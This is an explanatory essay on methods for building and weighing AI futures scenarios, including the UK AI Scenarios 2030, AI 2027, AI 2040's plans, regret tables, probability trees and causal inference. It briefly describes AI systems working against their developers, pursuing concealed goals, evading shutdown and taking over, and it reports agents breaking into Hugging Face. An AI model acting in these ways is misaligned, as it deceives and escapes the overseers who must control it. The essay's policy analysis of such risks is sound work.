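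Researchers have built AI scenarios by combining uncertain factors, writing a single forecast forward in time, and working out what would happen if governments took their advice.

### Combining uncertain factors

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a report by the British Government Office for Science, describes five possible worlds. It updates a set of scenarios that officials built in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five factors that were both important and very uncertain, and wrote down two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They compared the outcomes with one another and threw out combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. The experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative, and officials wrote each one up as a story.

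For the 2026 update, officials separated job losses from adoption, because people might use AI widely without losing many jobs to it. The six factors are now capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each has a score from 1 to 5, which gives 15,625 possible combinations, so choosing five of them depends heavily on judgement.

| Scenario | What AI can do | What else happens |
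|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Legal, social and safety concerns limit its use, and few jobs disappear |
| Open Frontier | The same | Freely available models nearly match the best, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Allies share safety standards, people stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms |
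| Transformation Economy | The same | Firms remove people from most tasks, and much of the profit goes overseas |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The US and China race, and AI systems pursue concealed goals |

The scenarios Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. Such pairs are useful because they show how much can vary when the technology stays the same. However, the scenarios mostly describe conditions rather than decisions. To turn "Allies share safety standards" into a branch, a forecaster has to ask which governments would write the standards, when, and what they might do instead.

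Officials left out any action by the British government so that departments can test several policies against the same scenario. This avoids the problem in the asteroid example, where the estimate already assumes that somebody responds. The scenarios do include other governments' choices, as part of global cooperation. Because each scenario assumes British inaction, it is not a forecast of what will happen to Britain.

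The British officials combined expert workshops with morphological analysis, and the Centre for Future Generations applied the same method to more factors. In morphological analysis, the analyst lists the states each factor could take, combines them in every possible way, and removes the contradictory combinations. The Centre started with 25 factors and kept nine. It dropped those that were mainly causes of the others, such as a public backlash, or mainly effects, such as job losses. It then defined each remaining factor as a yes-or-no event. For instance, automated AI research counts as a yes if AI agents could make the whole research process at least three times faster, even if nobody uses them that way.

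Nine such factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. To narrow these down, the team at the Centre for Future Generations looked for pairs and triplets that didn't belong together. For example, it ruled out an escalating American–Chinese AI race without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not make AI a security priority without the rapid gains that such research brings. If we strictly apply the four rules the Centre describes, 210 combinations remain. The team grouped the combinations it kept into about ten types. *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five core scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several control advanced AI.

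With this method, one bad rule removes a whole group of futures before anyone has looked at them. For example, two governments might start an expensive race because they expect automated research, years before it arrives. The Centre also left out futures in which powerful open models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these less relevant to policymakers, not unlikely, so a future's absence from such a set is no evidence against it.

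### Writing one forecast forward

*AI 2027* follows a single path in much more detail. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it is a "scenario forecast" that proceeds year by year and month by month from its publication date. According to the scenario's website, the team wrote the first period, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process.

By autumn 2027 in the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain relies on an AI system, Agent-4, for its research. Staff find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. A Chinese rival is only months behind, and a committee of company and government leaders has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, they keep using it, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the slowdown ending, they investigate, shut Agent-4 down and build systems whose reasoning people can follow.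 Humanity survives, but a small group ends up with extraordinary power.

The team wrote the race ending first, without aiming for a particular result. It then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares the slowdown ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, because it shows that success is possible but offers little strategy. The team reached the first ending by asking what would happen next and the second by looking for a way out, so presenting two endings doesn't imply that they are equally likely.

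The committee's vote is a good example of a choice point. Writing the scenario forward also shows why the committee is under so much pressure, since China has caught up partly by stealing an earlier model. But the scenario doesn't follow the branch in which OpenBrain's security prevented the theft. A forecaster using this method can mark each point where somebody might have acted differently, then write a page on the one or two that would change the ending most.

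### Writing out a recommendation

A prescriptive scenario shows what its authors think should happen. In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, AI companies are on course to automate their research fully in 2030. AI dominates the 2028 American election, and in 2029 the president can respond in five ways. The table draws on *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers.

| Plan | What the United States does | What follows |
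|---|---|---|
| A: Verified slowdown | Makes a deal with China to track computing power and slow down | Most countries join, and superintelligence waits until 2040 |
| B: Fight China | Merges its leading labs under the president and sabotages China's | By 2031 the president faces pressure either to hand control to AI or to escalate towards war |
| C: Burn the lead | Fails to agree on inspections with China; the leading lab pauses | Rivals catch up, and the lab resumes with somewhat more safety work |
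| D: Race | Regulates lightly and tries to win | AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year |
| S: Shut it all down | Seeks an indefinite global halt | Existing models keep running, research becomes taboo, and covert projects appear |

Most of the scenario is about Plan A. In 2029, owners of large data centres declare their chips, the two countries inspect each other's facilities, and everyone stops training new models. Research resumes in 2030, but companies have to publish almost all of it. Governments try to make progress depend on computing power more than on better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once it has spread. They pause again in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and spend five years making it trustworthy.

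China and the United States don't have to trust each other, because each can destroy the other's machines. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the Americans and Canadians would move to seize the Chinese data centres, but China would destroy the centres first. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia.

Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that he wants the transition to take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year. Plan B might also allow more time, but AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* argues that it would concentrate power, since leaders could cite strategic reasons for keeping the best models to themselves. A later deal would also be harder to verify because both countries would have spent years building chips as adversaries. The group is more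 sympathetic to Plan S and thinks it might be better than Plan A. It prefers Plan A mainly because it expects a complete halt to break down within a decade or so, with less progress on safety by then. Someone who thinks that a halt could last, or that making AI safe is much harder than the group expects, has good reason to choose Plan S.

Hamamoto explains that when the team began *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds of such fast progress by 2027, and that 2030 played the same role for Larsen. The shift from 2027 to 2030 is therefore partly due to the change of author and only partly due to revised views.

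AI Futures Project recommends that governments carry out Plan A, though its members put the chance of that at 15% or less. It presents what happens after adoption as a prediction, so most of *AI 2040* is a forecast conditional on governments adopting the plan.

The condition covers much more than the decision in 2029. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good choices throughout, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have reason to. The predicted effects therefore depend on about eleven years of good American decisions, spanning at least two more presidential elections. If the plan needed ten further good decisions, each 90% likely given the earlier ones (invented figures), the chance of getting all ten would be about 35%.

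### Testing a policy by writing its success story

The AI Futures Project chose to write a story partly to test its own advice. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail when somebody tries to write a plausible scenario in which they improve the world. After each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether each actor is doing the best it can for itself, given what the others are doing.

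One policy that fails this test is legal liability, which would make AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. The group applies it to the scenario in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to do research 50 times faster but isn't sure whether it can trust Agent-4. OpenBrain's Chinese competitor is two months behind. If OpenBrain continues, it may lose control of Agent-4, and if it stops, it loses the lead. A liability law may have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it doesn't help with this decision, because a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage and no courts will be operating after an AI takeover.

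The group accepts that liability could work well against other dangers, such as criminals misusing a product, or as part of a larger package. A policy that fails in one scenario may succeed in another, so people mostly learn from the test which future they are arguing about. A fair tester would also write the scenario in which the policy has the best chance of working, and ask how likely that scenario is.

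Scrutiny can also improve a plan. While drafting *AI 2040*, the team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause early in the story, but realised that the technology to verify a pause mostly didn't exist. The team added a crash programme to develop that technology and changed its advice on what governments should do first.

A plan that passes can still be a bad one. The group lists several other drawbacks of the method, including that a story doesn't show which details its writers are sure of, and that working one out can make them overconfident. One reader objected to the question about self-interest because some leaders act on ego or whim. A forecaster can allow for this by writing one branch in which a leader does something that makes no strategic sense.

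### What critics say about AI 2040

Readers have had trouble separating the hopes in *AI 2040* from the predictions. Mowshowitz reports that Richard Ngo, who helped improve the drafts, found it hard to tell which parts were goals and which were included for realism. In the scenario, for example, people hand control to AI in 2040, though both Ngo and the scenario's writers would prefer a slower handover. Séb Krier, who has worked for the British government, adds that it is easy to design a scenario that favours a chosen outcome, and that detail makes it look more coherent than it is. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team replies that coherence is hard to achieve because ideas it liked kept turning out to conflict. It concedes that it should have separated description from recommendation more clearly. Both sides have a point, since requiring consistency rules out many stories but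 still leaves a writer many to choose from.

A related complaint is that the scenario assumes the political change its policy needs. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that nobody can test a policy this way. The objection is strong against using *AI 2040* as evidence that a deal is likely, but weaker against using it to show what a deal would have to contain. Kokotajlo has also changed his mind about the order of events. In a late July interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he argued that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Congress would then be the first choice point and a summit the second.

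The deal also says little about how governments would settle disputes. A critic on the forum LessWrong points out in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* that the two countries would each put their economy at the other's mercy without agreed procedures for deciding which research to ban. In the scenario, a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, makes that decision. The critic adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether a dangerous AI project had begun. One of the scenario's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and still thought a loose deal was safer than none. The division of resources may be just as contentious. According to Hamamoto, the United States gets 35% of computing power and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%.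 China would be giving up a lot, since it already installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, raises the most worrying technical objection. Under the deal, computing power keeps growing while governments hold back software, so if the deal broke down, an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) would be faster than it would have been without the delay. Davidson uses the group's own estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an explosion about five times as fast. Computing power grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so the explosion would be 5² = 25 times as fast in 2033 and 5⁴ = 625 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033, or 14 hours in 2040.

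The team answers that governments would destroy the machines first. That might work in 2033, but by 2040 governments would have less than a day to agree that the deal had failed and to act, unless they had automated the response. A better reply is that the danger depends on knowledge as well as speed. Ten years of research might have shown people how to build a safe superintelligence, or at least how to recognise an unsafe one.

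Other readers worry about publishing AI research. In the LessWrong discussion, one wanted legal limits on sharing new methods, in case someone found a way to build a superintelligence on modest hardware. A writer from AI Futures Project replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to them if this harm could be reduced. Another participant noted that if only the American and Chinese governments had such a method, either could use it secretly.

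The economic forecasts have also drawn criticism, especially growth of about 50% in 2032. Mowshowitz finds them too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. People who don't expect superintelligence in the near future reject the premise, and he agrees they should oppose the plan. The team has invited others to write competing scenarios, and *Additional research for Plan A* asks for some about plans that are less desirable but easier to carry out. Those would be particularly useful to a forecaster, who needs to know about the likely compromises as well as the ideal.

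### Probabilities or plausibility?

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It argues that people facing deep uncertainty don't know the full range of possible outcomes, and that more data or calculation can't fix this. But it also expects a few companies to go on dominating frontier AI until 2030, which implies that Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete, is one of the less likely scenarios. Readers who miss this may treat all five scenarios as equally likely and give Take-Off a 20% chance, which the Office didn't intend.

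Climate researchers have argued for a quarter of a century about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 emissions scenarios without probabilities. The following year, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider complained in *Nature* that users would have to guess the odds themselves, though they knew less than the experts who had declined to give any. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, so nobody can assign them probabilities in the way a physicist would.

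Schneider's worry proved justified. Many later studies used RCP8.5, the highest pathway in a newer set, as "business as usual", although it leads to more than 4°C of warming by 2100. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this use misleading, because the pathway's designers had meant it as a high-end case and it required coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended it the same year, arguing that total emissions since 2005 had matched it closely and that it was still useful up to 2050. These positions are compatible, because a pathway can fit the 15 years to 2020 and still be a poor default for 2100. UNEP's latest projection under current policies is 2.8°C. An engineer may still want to test a sea wall against RCP8.5, as long as she doesn't present it as the expected case.

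Grübler and Nakićenović's argument applies best to a reader's own decisions. The British government can decide British policy, but not what China or OpenAI will do, and probabilities for their choices would help it plan. A forecaster can therefore leave the reader's choice open and give conditional probabilities for everybody else's.

Assigning probabilities to scenarios is difficult because detailed stories seem more likely than they are. Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone, and judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. In a test that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in a 1983 paper, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be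 suspended. The average estimates were 0.14% for the first question and 0.47% for the second, although every future that fits the second also fits the first.

With invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI-assisted attack blacks out a major city by 2030. The great powers have a 25% chance of agreeing on limits if that happens and a 2.5% chance if it doesn't.

| Future | Calculation | Chance |
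|---|---|---|
| Attack, then limits | 0.2 × 25% | 5% |
| Limits without an attack | 0.8 × 2.5% | 2% |
| Limits by any route | 5% + 2% | 7% |

The story with the attack is less likely than the statement that governments will agree on limits (5% against 7%), but many people would find it more convincing because it has a cause, a shock and a response. Adding details such as the name of the city or a speech at the United Nations would lower the story's probability further. The forecaster should therefore assign her probability to the branch ("limits by 2030") and treat the story as one example of how it could happen.

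Writing many scenarios can cause a similar error. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that when experts imagined detailed routes to several futures, they raised the probability of each so much that the total was well over 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this. Forecasters can guard against it by estimating the probabilities of the broad branches before writing any stories, and checking afterwards that the revised figures still add up to 100%.

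### Choosing a policy without probabilities

Scenarios can be very useful to planners even without probabilities. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described one way to use them, now known as robust decision making. Planners propose several policies, use a computer model to test each one in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then try to fix the policy and test it again. The aim is a policy that does acceptably in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

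They often measure failure by regret, the difference between how a policy does in a given future and how the best available policy would have done there. Suppose a government can wait, introduce strict rules on advanced AI now, or prepare in stages by training inspectors now and applying strict rules only when AI crosses a stated capability threshold. The table shows invented costs for three of the British scenarios in billions of pounds, with regret in brackets.

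| Policy | Slow Burn | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 20 (10) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Prepare in stages | 5 (5) | 10 (0) | 50 (20) | 20 |
| Strict rules now | 30 (30) | 15 (5) | 30 (0) | 30 |

Preparing in stages has the smallest "largest regret" in the table, so a cautious planner would choose it without estimating any probabilities. If the probability of Take-Off is between about 9% and 20%, preparing in stages also has the lowest average cost, however the remaining probability is divided between the other two scenarios. Two officials who estimate the probability of Take-Off at 10% and 18% can therefore agree on the policy without resolving their disagreement. The difference would still matter if their estimates were 2% and 60%.

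The method can't correct a badly chosen set of scenarios. If the planners had left out Take-Off as too implausible, the largest regret from waiting would have fallen from 70 to 10, and waiting would have looked better than strict rules. Leaving a scenario out has the same effect on this table as giving it a probability of zero. The result depends just as much on the invented costs, and officials who favour one policy have an incentive to understate its costs.

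Planners can also use a regret table to improve a policy. Preparing in stages does worst in Take-Off, probably because the strict rules arrive too late. Suppose a lower capability threshold added £3 billion to the policy's cost in each of the other two scenarios but cut its cost in Take-Off from £50 billion to £38 billion. The policy's largest regret would then fall from £20 billion to £8 billion.

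## Combining the branches into probabilities

Officials can use a regret table to choose a policy without agreeing on the odds. But deciding how worried to be, or how much to spend on prevention, requires an overall probability, which is calculated by adding up the branches of a probability tree. The plans in *AI 2040* make a good worked example because its team has published estimates of how likely each plan is and how well it would turn out.

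### Adding up the plans in AI 2040

Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's six authors, wrote a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*. Hamamoto reproduces Lifland's estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. Five of the authors (Lifland, Kokotajlo, Larsen, Romeo Dean and Ryan Greenblatt) also estimated how likely each plan is to happen. The supplement divides the plan to burn the lead into Plan C, in which the leading company slows down by at least a month on its own, and Plan C+, in which domestic regulation slows the companies by at least two months.

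Each range of odds in the table runs from the authors' lowest estimate to their highest. To get one number per plan, we can take the midpoint of each range. The midpoints add up to 89.5%, so dividing each by 0.895 makes them sum to 100%.

| Plan | Authors' odds | Midpoint | Share | Chance of avoiding takeover | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Verified slowdown | 3–15% | 9% | 10.1% | 72% | 7.2% |
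| B: Fight China | 8–15% | 11.5% | 12.8% | 50% | 6.4% |
| C+: Domestic regulation | 8–25% | 16.5% | 18.4% | 45% | 8.3% |
| C: Burn the lead | 10–20% | 15% | 16.8% | 40% | 6.7% |
| D: Race | 25–50% | 37.5% | 41.9% | 25% | 10.5% |
| Total | | 89.5% | 100% | | 39.1% |

The overall chance of avoiding a takeover is about 39%. This figure combines one author's views on outcomes with five authors' views on politics, and it uses midpoints as a simplification, so it isn't the team's own forecast. We can check the simplification for Plan D, where Hamamoto gives all five answers: 50% from Larsen, 30% from Kokotajlo and from Dean, 28% from Greenblatt and 25% from Lifland. Their average is 32.6%, below the midpoint of 37.5% because Larsen's answer is much higher than the others. Using the average instead raises the overall chance only to 40%.

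Rescaling also assumes that the missing 10.5% of futures would turn out like the rest. They include Plan S (the indefinite halt), which the supplement counts under "other", and presumably a "Plan E", in which companies spend less than 1% of their resources on safety. The total probability of avoiding a takeover would be 46% if all of these futures avoided one, and 35% if none did.

Lifland also put the chance of a "great future" at 42% under Plan A, 25% under B and C+, 20% under C and 10% under D. Weighted by the same shares, these estimates give an overall chance of just under 20%. By his estimates, about half of the futures that avoid a takeover are still not great, presumably because of the other dangers the team worries about, such as dictatorship and war.

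### Which inputs matter

Forecasters use sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time, to see how much the total depends on each. If a plan becomes more likely and the others shrink in proportion, then

change in the total = change in the plan's share × (chance of success under the plan − average chance under the others)

The chance of avoiding a takeover is 72% under Plan A and averages 35.5% under the other four plans. If Plan A's share rises by ten points, the total chance therefore rises by 0.10 × (72 − 35.5), or about 3.7 points. The increase would be 4.7 points if all ten points came from Plan D, and 2.2 if they all came from Plan B.

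The next table varies each input across the range of the authors' opinions. The estimates for outcomes under Plans A and D come from their individual views, which rest on looser assumptions than Lifland's. The estimates for Plan C are their opinions of how its story would end.

| Input | Range among the authors | Overall chance of avoiding takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding takeover under Plan D | 10–55% | 33–52% |
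| Avoiding takeover under Plan C | 30–80% | 37–46% |
| Plan D's share | 25–50% | 43–37% |
| Plan A's share | 3–15% | 37–41% |
| Avoiding takeover under Plan A | 70–81% | 39–40% |

The total depends most on what would happen in a race. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D, and Greenblatt gives 55%. Switching between their answers moves the total by 19 points, more than four times as much as switching between the lowest and highest estimates of how likely Plan A is. Someone who wants a better overall forecast should therefore first study whether companies could keep control of their AI systems while racing, and then whether governments will adopt Plan A.

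Changing one input at a time understates the uncertainty, because the same belief can affect several branches. Someone who thinks AI is fairly easy to control, for example, will be more optimistic about Plans A, C and D. Setting all three outcomes to the authors' lowest figures gives a total of 31%, and setting them to the highest gives 59%.

An input that barely affects the total can still matter to someone choosing a plan. Lifland thinks Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 percentage points compared with Plan D. Every author's estimate for Plan A lies between 70% and 81%, so the gain must be at least 60 points for Kokotajlo and at most 26 for Greenblatt. They disagree greatly about the danger of racing, but all expect Plan A to be much safer.

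### Checking that the numbers belong together

The supplement puts the odds of Plan A at 3–15%. An August 2026 summary, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives 5–20%, but for the broader event of Plan A "or something like it". Using the second range would raise the total by only about one point.

Individual authors have also changed their minds. In an August interview, Lawfare's host said that Kokotajlo had raised Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut Plan D, the worst plan, from 30% to 20% after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The other seven points probably went to Plans B, C+ or C, which are only somewhat better than Plan D. If so, Lifland's outcome estimates imply that the overall chance of avoiding a takeover rose by about 3 points.

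Estimates also vary with definitions. Greenblatt (2025) used similar letters for an earlier set of plans and put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under his Plan A and 75% under his Plan E. That implies a 93% chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan A, compared with at most 81% in his later estimate for *AI 2040*. The two Plan As aren't identical, so the difference doesn't show how far he changed his mind. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of "total catastrophe" even under Plan A. That is lower than any of the authors' takeover estimates for the plan, perhaps because he doesn't count every takeover as a total catastrophe.

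Before multiplying two estimates, a forecaster should check that they refer to the same event. Lifland's outcome estimates assume that the United States attempts a plan, but the authors' odds are for the plan happening. If half of all attempts at Plan A collapsed into a race, these two events would have very different probabilities. Lifland's estimates also assume a start in early 2029. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which implies about a 50% chance that the decision would come after AI had taken over the research.

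The outcome estimates are also medians across different ways of carrying out each plan, but the sum requires averages. As an invented example, suppose Plan A is equally likely to be botched, adequate or excellent, with a 30%, 72% or 85% chance of avoiding a takeover, respectively. The median is 72%, but the average is about 62%.

### Why a conditional probability is not an effect

The ten-point increase in Plan A's share could come from a forecaster learning something that makes the plan look more likely, or from a government deciding to pursue it. The sum increases by the same amount in both cases, but the forecaster can't assume that the government's decision would improve the world by that much.

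In an invented example, AI is equally likely to be severely or mildly dangerous. Governments are more likely to sign a treaty if the danger is severe (30%) than if it is mild (5%). In severe cases, the chance of a good outcome is 50% with a treaty and 30% without one. In mild cases, it is 80% with a treaty and 60% without. The treaty therefore adds 20 percentage points in both cases. The table applies these probabilities to a thousand possible futures.

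| | Futures with a treaty | Good ones | Futures without a treaty | Good ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe danger | 150 | 75 | 350 | 105 |
| Mild danger | 25 | 20 | 475 | 285 |
| Total | 175 | 95 (54%) | 825 | 390 (47%) |

The chance of a good outcome is 54% given a treaty and 47% given no treaty. This 7-point difference is about a third of the treaty's true effect, because 86% of the futures with a treaty are severely dangerous, compared with 42% of those without. The level of danger is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the decision and the outcome.

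To find the effect, the forecaster has to compare the same mixture of worlds with and without the treaty. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where do(T) means that somebody brings the treaty about and s stands for the level of danger,

P(G | do(T)) = Σ P(G | T, s) × P(s)

Each calculation averages over the two levels of danger, which are equally likely. If every world has a treaty, the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65%. If no world has one, the chance is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 45%. The difference is 20 points, which is the correct estimate of the treaty's effect.

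The raw comparison can overstate or understate the treaty's effect, depending on when governments sign. In every row of the next table, the treaty adds 20 points at both levels of danger.

| Chance of a treaty if danger is severe | If it is mild | Good outcome given a treaty | Given no treaty | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 76% | 43% | +33 points |
| 17.5% | 17.5% | 65% | 45% | +20 points |
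| 30% | 5% | 54% | 47% | +7 points |
| 80% | 5% | 52% | 55% | −3 points |

In the last row, a treaty that helps in every world appears to do harm. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. The same thing happens when doctors give an effective drug mainly to their sickest patients, who then die more often than patients who didn't get it.

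The 54% and the 47%, weighted by the chance of a treaty, give the correct overall probability, 48.5%, but a government deciding whether to sign should use the 65% and the 45%. Lifland's 72% for Plan A may be an estimate of the plan's effect, if he imagined the United States attempting it in the world he expects in 2029. But if he imagined learning that the attempt had happened, he would also have had to consider what led to it, such as a frightening accident or an unusually competent administration. A competent administration would probably do better under the other plans too, in which case some of the 47-point advantage over Plan D would be due to the people in charge and not the plan.

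### Prediction markets and futarchy

Conditional prediction markets have the same problem. A contract might pay $1 if governments sign the treaty and the outcome is good. If they don't sign, the exchange cancels the trade and refunds the money. A well-informed trader would pay 54 cents for this contract in the first example, and 47 cents for the matching contract that applies only if there is no treaty. The prices would be accurate conditional forecasts, but the 7-cent gap would be a poor estimate of the treaty's effect.

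The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using such markets to govern. Under his system, futarchy, citizens vote on a measure of national welfare, and speculators bet on how each proposed policy would affect it. The government adopts a policy if market prices indicate that welfare will be higher with it than without it. Hanson set out the idea in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, which he first circulated in 2000. Futarchy attracts people who worry that officials ignore evidence, because a trader who knows better than the officials can make money by correcting the price.

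In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* that these markets can't reliably guide decisions, because traders price the outcome they expect if a decision is made, which can differ from the outcome the decision would cause. Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that this problem arises when decisions depend on information that prices don't yet reflect, and that good market design can mostly remove the problem. If the price alone determines the decision and reflects everything anyone knows, people learn nothing more about the world from the decision.

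An invented example shows what they disagree about. A regulator has to choose between two ways of auditing AI companies. The old method works 60% of the time. The new one is equally likely to work 90% of the time or 20% of the time, an average of 55%. The regulator will pick whichever method has the higher market price, and the exchange will cancel all bets on the other. There is a 50% chance that somebody who has tested the new method will trade before the decision.

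An ordinary trader considering the new method should reason as follows. There is a 25% chance that an informed trader will push the price up because the method is excellent. There is also a 25% chance that one will push it down because the method is poor, in which case the ordinary trader gets her money back. Otherwise, nobody informed will trade, and her contract will have a 55% chance of paying. If the regulator picks the new method in that last case, the contract is worth

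(0.25 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.55) / 0.75 = 67 cents

The refund protects traders from the worst case, so they will pay 67 cents for a method that works 55% of the time. Since 67 is more than 60, the regulator mistakenly picks the new method when nobody informed has traded.

Dynomight is therefore right that letting the market decide doesn't by itself remove the bias, though in this example the flaw is fairly small, as Hanson argues. Following the market succeeds 65% of the time, compared with 60% for always using the old method and 67.5% for a market without the flaw. If the regulator announced in advance when it would decide, traders could see that no informed trade had arrived and would lower the price to 55 cents. Letting insiders trade would also help, because the price would reflect their knowledge sooner.

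These fixes would do less for a treaty on advanced AI. No government is likely to let a market decide whether it signs, so the presidents would decide, partly using intelligence that traders hadn't seen. If a treaty has a 17.5% chance, there is an 82.5% chance that the exchange will cancel the trades that depend on it, which leaves traders little reason to research the question. Traders also couldn't collect winnings from a correct bet on human extinction.

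### Isolating the effect of a decision

Randomising is the most reliable remedy. If a lottery decides who gets a policy, the policy can't be more common in dangerous cases, so the difference in outcomes reflects the policy's effect plus chance. A regulator with enough inspectors for only half of the data centres on its list could choose which to inspect at random, then compare the rate of security failures in the inspected and uninspected centres. Forecasters could bet on the difference beforehand.

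If a lottery settles only some decisions, the market should count only the bets on those decisions. Suppose officials settled 10% of decisions like the treaty by tossing a coin and the rest as before. If every bet counted, the apparent effect would rise from 7 points to only 10, because most of the treaties would still be signed in dangerous worlds. If only the bets on coin-toss decisions counted, the prices would show the full 20 points, but the exchange would have to cancel at least 90% of trades. A lottery is not feasible for a single agreement between the United States and China.

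Forecasters can instead ask separate questions for each level of danger. In the treaty example, they would ask how likely a good outcome is with and without a treaty, first assuming the danger is severe and then assuming it is mild. Nobody can observe "severe danger" directly, so the questions have to use a measurable substitute, such as whether an independent evaluator has reported by a given date that an AI system can evade shutdown.

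The substitute has to be accurate. If the evaluator's report correctly separates severe from mild danger 80% of the time, comparing worlds with the same report and averaging over the two possible reports gives an apparent effect of 10 points, only slightly better than the raw 7. A report that was right 95% of the time would give 16 points. Forecasters who adjust for a weak indicator may think they have removed the bias when most of it remains.

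The indicator should also describe the world before the decision. If a treaty works by stopping companies from training stronger models, comparing futures in which AI models do equally dangerous things would hide much of its benefit. A forecaster should therefore choose an indicator dated before the treaty could take effect.

The remaining option is to ask about the intervention directly. A question for a panel might read: "Suppose both governments bring this text into force on 1 July 2028. Assume that AI's abilities, recent accidents and relations between the two countries up to that date are whatever you would have expected anyway. What is the chance of a good outcome by 2040?" The second sentence is meant to stop panellists inferring that something alarming must have happened to produce the treaty. They should then answer the same question, but supposing that both governments refuse to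 sign.

Only one of the two situations will ever occur, so nobody can check the estimated effect in a single case. The panellists' understanding of cause and effect also limits how accurate their answers can be. But the answers at least estimate the number that a decision-maker needs.

### A design to copy from nuclear policy

Researchers have already tried something similar for the risk from nuclear weapons, which also depends on a few governments. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. In a second survey a month later, nearly all of them estimated how much six named policies would reduce that risk. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

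The participants' two favourite policies were a crisis communications network and failsafe reviews. The network would link the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and withstand physical damage and cyberattacks. In the reviews, each of those states would look for ways its weapons might go off by accident or mistake. Williams and colleagues also asked how likely each policy was, given a decision within three years, and how likely it would be if somebody spent $500 million promoting it. The table gives the median answers.

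| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Reduction in risk from the network | 25% | 15% |
| Reduction in risk from the reviews | 20% | 10% |
| Reduction in risk from all six policies | 50% | 42% |
| Chance of the network, then with $500 million | 15%, 25% | 10%, 18% |
| Chance of the reviews, then with $500 million | 15%, 30% | 7%, 10% |

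The two groups disagreed fivefold about the risk of catastrophe but much less about how far the six policies together would reduce it. If forecasters are asked for a percentage reduction, readers who disagree about the size of a danger can therefore each apply it to their own estimate. That would be useful for AI, where estimates of the risk differ even more.

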